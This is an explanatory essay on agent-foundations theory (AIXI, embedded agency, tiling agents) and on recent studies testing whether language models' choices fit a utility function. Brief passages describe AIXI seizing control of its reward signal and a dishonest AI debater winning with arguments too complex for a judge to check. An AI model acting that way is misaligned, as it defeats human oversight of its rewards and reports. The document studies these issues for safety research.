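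Yudkowsky infers that people who cannot say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power are still confused about what the work consists of. Part of this follows logically, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, which makes every practical solution an unbounded one too. But working out the theory first may not be the fastest way to a practical solution. People can also build something that works and understand it afterwards, as they have with much of modern machine learning. Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who thinks current algorithms are close to a safe AI will have less sympathy for such basic work.

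In 2015, MIRI explained why it wanted to understand how a smarter-than-human search process works before running one. It cited a case from 2002, in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillating circuit. One design had none of the capacitors a human engineer would use. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with no radio waves would never have revealed the problem. MIRI's researchers expected worse surprises from a search process smarter than they were.

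### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, Shannon's counterpart in AI theory, proposed AIXI in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every program that could be producing what it has seen. It weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which favours simple explanations. This weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction.

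AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule as follows:

```
aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ]
          × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current step, and m is the last step. The second line adds up the weights of all programs q that output exactly those observations and rewards when the universal computer U runs them on those actions. ℓ(q) is the length of q. The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now on. The alternating "max" and "Σ" work like Shannon's tree, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do, whereas a chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

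Suppose AIXI is at its last step and only two programs still fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has 2³ = 8 times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89 for the left button and 1/9 × 10 ≈ 1.11 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it will probably get no reward.

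Program length depends on the choice of U, so somebody must choose AIXI's prior, much as with the Bayesian and the coin. Demski and Garrabrant report that, given that choice and some further assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment a computer could simulate.

Yudkowsky calls AIXI a "watershed moment" for alignment, mainly because it was specified precisely enough for people to say exactly what was wrong with it. AIXI maximizes a reward signal, so it would try to take control of the device that sends the signal if it could get access. Because the formula was explicit, nobody could answer this objection by saying they had meant something else.

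MIRI used the same exactness to find out what AIXI leaves unsolved. One example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method doesn't help, because it treats each program as a black box and uses only the rewards the program outputs. To pursue its goal, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count their bonds. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI's researchers did not know how to write this program for a computer of any size, and took that as a sign that an idea was missing.

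### The agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, compare AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold every possible game in his head. Nothing in the game can reach his brain. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same materials, as any real AI would be.

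AIXI's guarantees do not hold for an agent like Emmy, because they assume that the true environment is among the programs AIXI considers. No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, so AIXI itself is not among those programs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when two AIXI agents meet, each becomes part of the other's environment, and neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment correctly. AIXI also assumes that nothing can interfere with its computation, so it cannot represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own head would destroy it.

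Even choosing becomes difficult, as Demski and Garrabrant show with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. So it would take the $5 if it found a proof of the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." The statement would then be true, because the agent never takes the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, an agent that can prove this can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

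Hutter has since worked on these criticisms himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI that expects the same kind of program to generate both its actions and what it receives in return. They test it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. The variant never settles on the right prediction for some sequences of actions, but an adversary chooses those actions, and the agent might never produce them itself. Once they rescale its predictions so that the probabilities add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment.

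Wyeth and Hutter prefer a repair that MIRI researchers published in 2015. It gives every agent access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that use the same device, and answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. Such agents can include one another among their hypotheses. They still need unlimited computing power and so remain logically omniscient, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know how the agents would handle improving themselves.

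This work went well as theory. It turned a vague worry about agents inside their worlds into theorems and at least partly repaired one of the gaps, but none of it involves an AI that anyone has built.

### Approving a successor

An agent inside its world can rewrite itself or build a replacement. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed the tiling agents problem of finding the simplest agent that would want to build a successor with the same goals. That successor would want to build another, and so on, like tiles across a floor.

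One answer is to let the agent simulate its successor exactly and check everything it would do. *Unbounded analysis* rejects this because it simplifies away the hard part of the problem. An agent must be larger than any agent it simulates exactly, so each successor would be weaker than the one before, whereas self-improvement is meant to produce more capable agents. Yudkowsky therefore adds the requirement that the agent approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing its exact actions, much as someone driving to a new city plans the route in advance but not each movement of the steering wheel.

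The next attempt used logic. Each agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it approves a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must be sure that whatever the successor proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent cannot affirm this even about its own reasoning, again because of Löb's theorem. If the agent could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it is provable, then it could prove every statement, including false ones.

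Two constructions avoided the difficulty for an infinite line of agents, though *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes them as having "a nonstandard flavor". Letting agents trust their future selves without reasons doesn't work either. Demski and Garrabrant note that such agents may put off a task forever, because they can always do it later.

Yudkowsky also warns against hiding the difficulty in an undefined term. For example, someone worried about the anvil might write that the agent adds up the effects of its actions on its rewards, plus the expected utility of any damage to its own hardware, without saying how to compute the last term. He says the warning sign for both mistakes is that the paper is very easy to write. This advice is useful, but it relies on the researcher's own sense of what is difficult. Nobody can run an unbounded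 program to see whether it fails, and Yudkowsky lists this as the method's classic weakness.

Recent work on tiling uses probability instead of proof, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Demski wrote in the discussion of *Seeking collaborators* that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach". *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves some first results for agents that maximize expected utility. These agents use updateless decision theory, which picks the response the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

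In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and has no later self to trust. In Yudkowsky's terms, this simplification removes the hard part of the problem.

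Their next version of the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead it to choose badly. Suppose the agent must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Pressing green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and one of each pays nothing. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red this time too, and would earn more by rewriting itself to choose both presses together. The proof therefore assumes that the agent never faces this kind of situation. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent's trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they look for weaker ones.

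They also write that tiling theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, a follow-up paper dropped the special class of self-modifying actions and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In 2026 Demski proposed, on the website of MATS, a research training programme, to model human scientific progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power, and to ask when one should trust the other. After more than a decade, the problem has a better statement and some partial theorems, but no equivalent of the procedure for perfect play in Shannon's first paper on computer chess.

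### Momentum or fitness

Many alignment researchers would rather study and adjust existing machine learning systems, a view that might be called ML pragmatism. In 2018, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who later debated the subject with Yudkowsky at length, gave one of the best-known statements of the doubts behind this view. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists have exact equations for momentum. Fitness is essential to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for a given animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment.

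Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the mindset that expects intelligence to be like momentum. This mindset makes several ideas seem natural, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, or that having contradictory preferences is very bad even for someone who is good at avoiding money pumps. Ngo did not say these ideas were all false, but he doubted the mindset, mainly because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He acknowledged that humans cope with many situations they did not evolve for, which is some evidence for realism, but noted that animals can also be fit in new environments and that this does not make fitness easy to formalize.

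By 2020 Ngo thought the disagreement was better described as one over how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AIs whose behaviour worries them. The concept of fitness illustrates the doubt. Fitness is a good concept, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and an organism that lives forever and has infinitely many offspring is not an obvious starting point for learning biology.

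Demski, who supports MIRI's kind of research, replied that his view of it did not depend on realism about rationality, and that other people's views probably did not either. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this made little difference, since fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which biologists value highly. He also denied that agent foundations is mainly about perfect reasoners. He said the field inherited them from Bayesian decision theory and that its researchers have been trying to make them more realistic. He gave the example of logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them and is used to study how a limited reasoner can improve.

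Ngo found this helpful and conceded that he had conflated how intelligence works with what it is. He still doubted that starting from the ideal would lead to much progress if the ideal was incoherent.

Another commenter accepted that a theory of fitness is interesting but said that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give one to an animal and watch. The commenter then proposed judging theories by how much can be built on them. A search engine rests on many layers of engineering, with logic gates near the bottom, and its designers can ignore the gates because the gates behave almost exactly as theory predicts. Rougher theories, such as those about how to run a company, can guide decisions directly but cannot support many layers. The commenter suspected that MIRI's theories would stay rough and that real AI systems would sit too many layers above them for the work to affect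 those systems.

Demski agreed that this was a crux. He hoped for a safety argument like those used in computer security, which depend on a few very likely assumptions and need no exact model of the attacker. The commenter answered that the assumptions would still have to be true of the system people actually build. This demand seems fair to methodologically minded readers on either side, but the tiling theorems do not yet meet it, because they assume agents with well-defined lists of possible actions and known effects.

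Somebody in the same discussion asked whether law-thinking commits Yudkowsky to the momentum view. It doesn't have to, because the law about expected scores would hold however untidy minds turned out to be, just as the Carnot limit applies to badly made engines as well as good ones. But we can learn little about how an engine works from a limit on its performance, and alignment researchers also need to know how minds work inside.

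### Blockhead

Ngo developed this point in *Against strong bayesianism*. He borrows the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine Blockhead, which is just a gigantic lookup table. If the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, Blockhead will behave like an ideal superintelligence for a million years. But studying it wouldn't teach anyone how an advanced AI thinks, because Blockhead looks up its actions instead of thinking.

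Ngo worries that an "idealized version" of a process may be a different kind of process. An ideal Bayesian of the Solomonoff type simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't match its observations, and human reasoning is not a limited version of that procedure.

He then imagines Alice, who takes literally the advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. Ideal Bayesians consider every hypothesis, so she proposes to spend time considering hypotheses about evil demons. They have exact probabilities, so she wants to give hers to more decimal places. They gain nothing from making predictions in advance, so she plans to stop testing her predictions. Her friend Bob talks her out of each idea, and Alice asks what is left of the advice.

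Yudkowsky's maze example answers part of Alice's objection, since copying one turn from the shortest path can leave a walker worse off. Alice has mistaken a standard for a set of instructions, but Bob still has to explain what the standard is useful for. Ngo thinks the useful parts of Bayesianism, such as judging probabilities by a scoring rule, would work just as well without any proof about ideal reasoners.

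One commenter answered with the Carnot engine again, and added a comparison with optics. Reading about optics doesn't improve anyone's eyesight, but it can help them work out that a line that looks bent is straight. Another commenter described a case from work, in which a large company's spelling checker combined a prior with evidence, although the staff had forgotten this. Over the years they had given the two different exponents because that fitted the data best. The commenter could see no good reason for the difference, investigated, and found that some of the test data was also in the training data. After the evaluation was fixed, performance improved. Bayes' rule helped to find the fault but didn't determine the final exponents, which were equal but still not 1, the value the rule would give.

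A further reply teased Ngo for wanting to judge each useful tool separately while ignoring the machine that kept producing them. Ngo answered that this track record was what was in dispute, since people may have discovered the tools in other ways and connected them to Bayes afterwards. The spelling checker is a good example for his critics, because the commenter says the mathematics raised the suspicion before the discovery was made. However, it is only one engineer's account, and the program already used Bayes' rule.

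Deep Blue searched part of the tree that Shannon's perfect chess player would search in full, so understanding the ideal meant understanding much of the real machine. MIRI's researchers never expected anyone to run AIXI. They hoped only that its concepts would apply to real AIs, as game trees had applied to real chess programs. That requires the AIs people build to do something recognizably like weighing hypotheses and comparing expected rewards. If they get good results by some quite different process, AIXI may be less like Shannon's player than like Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined program that converses by looking up stored replies, and understanding it may not help much in understanding them.

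## Whether the laws describe real AI systems

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the dangers of advanced AI in a text chat and published the transcript. Yudkowsky expected any AI that could solve hard new problems to choose its actions by their predicted outcomes, roughly as expected utility theory describes, and he thought this would make it dangerous. Ngo asked him what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory.

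### Ngo's request for predictions

Yudkowsky began with the Apollo programme. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna, and they later got people to the Moon. He took this as strong evidence that choosing actions by their outcomes is a simple pattern that can carry over to problems very unlike those that produced it.

Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky said there were few to offer, because people already know most of what expected utility theory predicts. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy sex. Evolution explains why organisms love sex instead of, say, rolling down hills, even if a sceptic calls the prediction common sense. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and combine these preferences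 and probabilities when they act.

Ngo answered that any theory can do that with facts everybody knows. Yudkowsky said this was true only of people who derive their predictions invalidly. But the dispute was about whether Yudkowsky had derived his own validly, and Ngo thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable way to find out. People have often overrated an elegant theory because it matched the data they already had. Evolution and probability theory had both led to new predictions as well as obvious ones, so if this theory was as deep as Yudkowsky believed, it should have done the same.

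Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions. Without them, he preferred to reason from the two large examples of general problem-solving available, natural selection and humans, and to adjust his confidence accordingly. He added that there would be no debate if this were a matter of thermodynamics. So he treated his expectations about AI as less well established than Carnot's limit, though he had used Carnot's engine to explain what a law of reasoning is.

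Ngo and Yudkowsky had already discussed Yudkowsky's argument that AI could become far more powerful by improving itself. The argument mattered less than he expected because deep learning produced powerful systems without self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought it was still correct about self-improvement. Ngo replied that it had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it much less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo thought the argument from expected utility to disaster needed the same premise.

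Yudkowsky made one advance prediction about large neural networks trained until they solve many novel problems. He expected them to tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and to divide limited resources between conflicting plans using roughly the product of the two weights.

This is a forecast about what training produces, so experiments can count against it, though not against the theorems, which also apply to inconsistent agents. The forecast would be doubtful if networks became much better at new problems without becoming more consistent, or if the product of their weights did not predict their behavior.

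### Bacteria

A commenter on the debate proposed a test in biology. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and also B into A, but they should not do both at once, because the round trip wastes energy. Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. If the theory holds, each substance, including those that carry energy, can be given a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. For example, if A is worth 3, B is worth 5 and a unit of energy is worth 1, the cell can use one unit of energy to turn A into B, because the ingredients are worth 4 and the product is worth 5. It should suppress the reaction that turns B back into A, because that loses value.

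The commenter had seen no data on whether this holds, and expected some exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. The commenter thought biologists who found an exception should look for a purpose they had missed. If there was none, the commenter would consider the exception very strong evidence against the theory.

Another commenter thought this sounded like a way to protect the theory from failure. Biologists can at least use it to decide where to look, but a search for an unknown purpose has no obvious end, so a failed prediction would take a long time to refute the theory.

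### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Yudkowsky's prediction was about neural networks, and researchers can now test parts of it on language models, the networks behind chatbots. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" when it is indifferent is counted as choosing each event 50% of the time.

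They then fitted a utility to each event. Their statistical model treats the utility of event x as a bell curve with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and gives the chance of choosing x over y as

```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

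This is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, particularly the result on gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a reason to look for. But another result in the same paper is evidence against the forecast. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

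Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × months of delay). Then $1,500 in six months is worth $938 today, and the agent takes $1,000 now instead. Two years earlier, the $1,500 would have been worth $375 and the $1,000 would have been worth $294, so the agent would have preferred to wait for the $1,500. It would pay a little to switch to the later payment and, two years on, pay again to switch back. The experiment always offered one payment immediately, so it could not detect such reversals. If larger models do reverse their preferences this way, they are becoming more consistent in how they value events but not in how they weigh delays.

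### Ladders

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not predict the next set well. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took events from *Utility Engineering* and added weaker and stronger versions of each, making "ladders" of seven rungs from worst to best. It kept 100 ladders and compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A model that fails this test is like someone who prefers tea to coffee, and good tea to ordinary tea, but coffee to good tea.

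The models knew which rungs were better. When they compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Against the unrelated statements, however, only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences rose without a single dip. Neither size nor reasoning before the answer had a simple effect:

| Model | Sequences with no dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
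| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest of its family) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest of its family) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that models don't become coherent just by becoming more capable. They acknowledge that companies often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

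A sequence fails the main test if there is even a small drop in how often the model chooses successive rungs, such as from 50% for the fourth to 48% for the fifth. The untuned base version of GLM-4.5 passed on only 10.1% of sequences, yet a curve that never falls fitted its choices better than those of almost any other model. Much of its failure must therefore come from small drops. Opus 4.6, which ranked first, had also written the ladders.

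A slightly noisy utility function could produce such inconsistencies, so the pass rates alone don't refute Yudkowsky's forecast. The comparison within the GPT-5.4 family counts more against it, because the forecast depends on consistency growing with problem-solving ability, and the largest model did worse than the middle one whether reasoning was on or off.

### From choices to effort

On LessWrong, a reader of *Utility Engineering* raised the familiar criticism that people's answers to survey questions may not match what they do in real life. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models something they apparently wanted. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical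 failures and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman just urged the models to make an effort. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse than offering nothing.

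Under expected utility theory, an agent with no other use for its effort should do its best for any prize it wants, so it need not work harder for a bigger one. But these models had effort to spare and did not use it for the outcomes they ranked highest. They may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have cared more about following instructions than about the prizes. Either way, the utilities from the survey did not guide how the models allocated effort, which is what Yudkowsky's prediction was about.

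### Multiplying the weights

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, came closer to testing the multiplication itself. They gave four models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how probable the disease was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions.

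Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for diagnosing it and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for ruling it out, so the model should rule it out. At 20%, both expected losses are 0.8, so the model should defer. At 70%, diagnosing the disease is best because its expected loss is only 0.3.

The models made the choice with the lowest expected cost in 61% to 82% of cases. When Yamin and colleagues included the model's own probability in the question, the figure rose to between 85% and 100%. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the strongest result, rising from 74.6% to 100%.

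These figures make the models look somewhat better than they should, because Yamin and colleagues fitted the costs to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a high cost of error easily explains. If a model weighs probability and value separately, correcting the probability should not change the costs. But when Yamin and colleagues supplied accurate probabilities, the models behaved as though the cost of deferring had risen. The costs that the models stated also matched only between 24% and 60% of their decisions.

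Other results fit the forecast better. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), much the same team found only small gaps between the strongest models' stated probabilities and their decisions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to take on tasks were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. But in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models how much a given user would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This counts less against Yudkowsky, since the models were estimating somebody else's preferences.

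*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers give the model its utility function and use problems with known correct probabilities. They can then tell a bad belief from a bad decision without guessing the model's preferences.

### Bayes inside the network

There is a better reason to expect Bayesian updating than consistent preferences. Language models begin their training by predicting text, and this stage uses the logarithmic score, the same one that favoured Bayes' rule in the coin example. It therefore penalizes a model directly for bad probabilities, but it does not use money pumps to penalize inconsistent preferences.

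In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on symbols from an artificial process with hidden states. An ideal observer could use Bayes' rule to track the probability of each hidden state, and the researchers recovered these probabilities from the network's internal activity with a linear map. The network had learned to represent them only because they help to predict the next symbol.

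That supports law-thinking where someone can work out the exact Bayesian answer, but a chatbot's statements about the world may still be incoherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies arguing that models' stated probabilities break the rules of probability. A network can predict text well and still give inconsistent probabilities when asked, since much of the text it learned from was written by people who are inconsistent in the same way.

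### Random mistakes

Coherence can also mean doing the same thing each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They divided error into two parts:

```
error = bias² + variance
```

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9 and its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 100%.

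They tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held among attempts at the same question, where accuracy was similar, so the pattern isn't fully explained by hard questions taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of error from variance on easy questions and a similar or larger share on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

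In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while models make steady progress towards the ideal. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its error-incoherence is 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and the same variance has an error-incoherence of 67%, although it is no more erratic and makes far fewer mistakes. If variance itself stopped falling on long tasks while models kept getting better at solving them, that would count against Yudkowsky's forecast. Averaging many attempts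 reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The tasks they used all had a known right answer, so they could not measure goals that nobody had specified. They also acknowledge that bias could dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong objective.

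### Where researchers have placed their bets

MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication in 2024. The largest new effort on theory is at Resolution, a nonprofit. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded it in 2026 under the name Sequent. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

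Its founders want reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, to expect that it will behave well in situations nobody could test. They think AI companies' mostly experimental work is unlikely to provide such reasons. They hope to prove that a training method becomes safe with enough data and time under certain assumptions, rather than that neural networks are safe, and then to move real training closer to those assumptions. This approach partly meets the demand that a theorem's assumptions be true of the system people build, though the founders accept that the assumptions may never hold exactly.

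In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example of how theory and experiment can work together. One proposal for supervising very capable AIs is to have two of them debate while a weaker judge decides who is right. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems. She found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Researchers then modeled the problem mathematically, but it still has no good solution.

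This differs from MIRI's habit of starting with unlimited computing power. A debater with unlimited power would find the flaw, so an unbounded analysis could miss the problem. Resolution still includes agent foundations among its areas of interest, and expects that some of its ideas could be applied to existing language models.

The founders also plan to have AI models do much of the mathematics and experimentation. They argue that theory makes this safer because a proof and an experiment can each expose false progress that the other misses. They are not confident that the plan will work in time, since models cannot yet judge which theorems are worth proving.

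Ngo had doubts in 2018 but has since moved much closer to the theorists. In 2026 he wrote that he respected Resolution for taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence remain to be discovered. He now suspects that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, and therefore that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with technical alignment. Neither view commits him to expected utility as the correct theory. He worries about Resolution's plan to automate research, because an AI that can do alignment research is very similar to one that can make AI more powerful.
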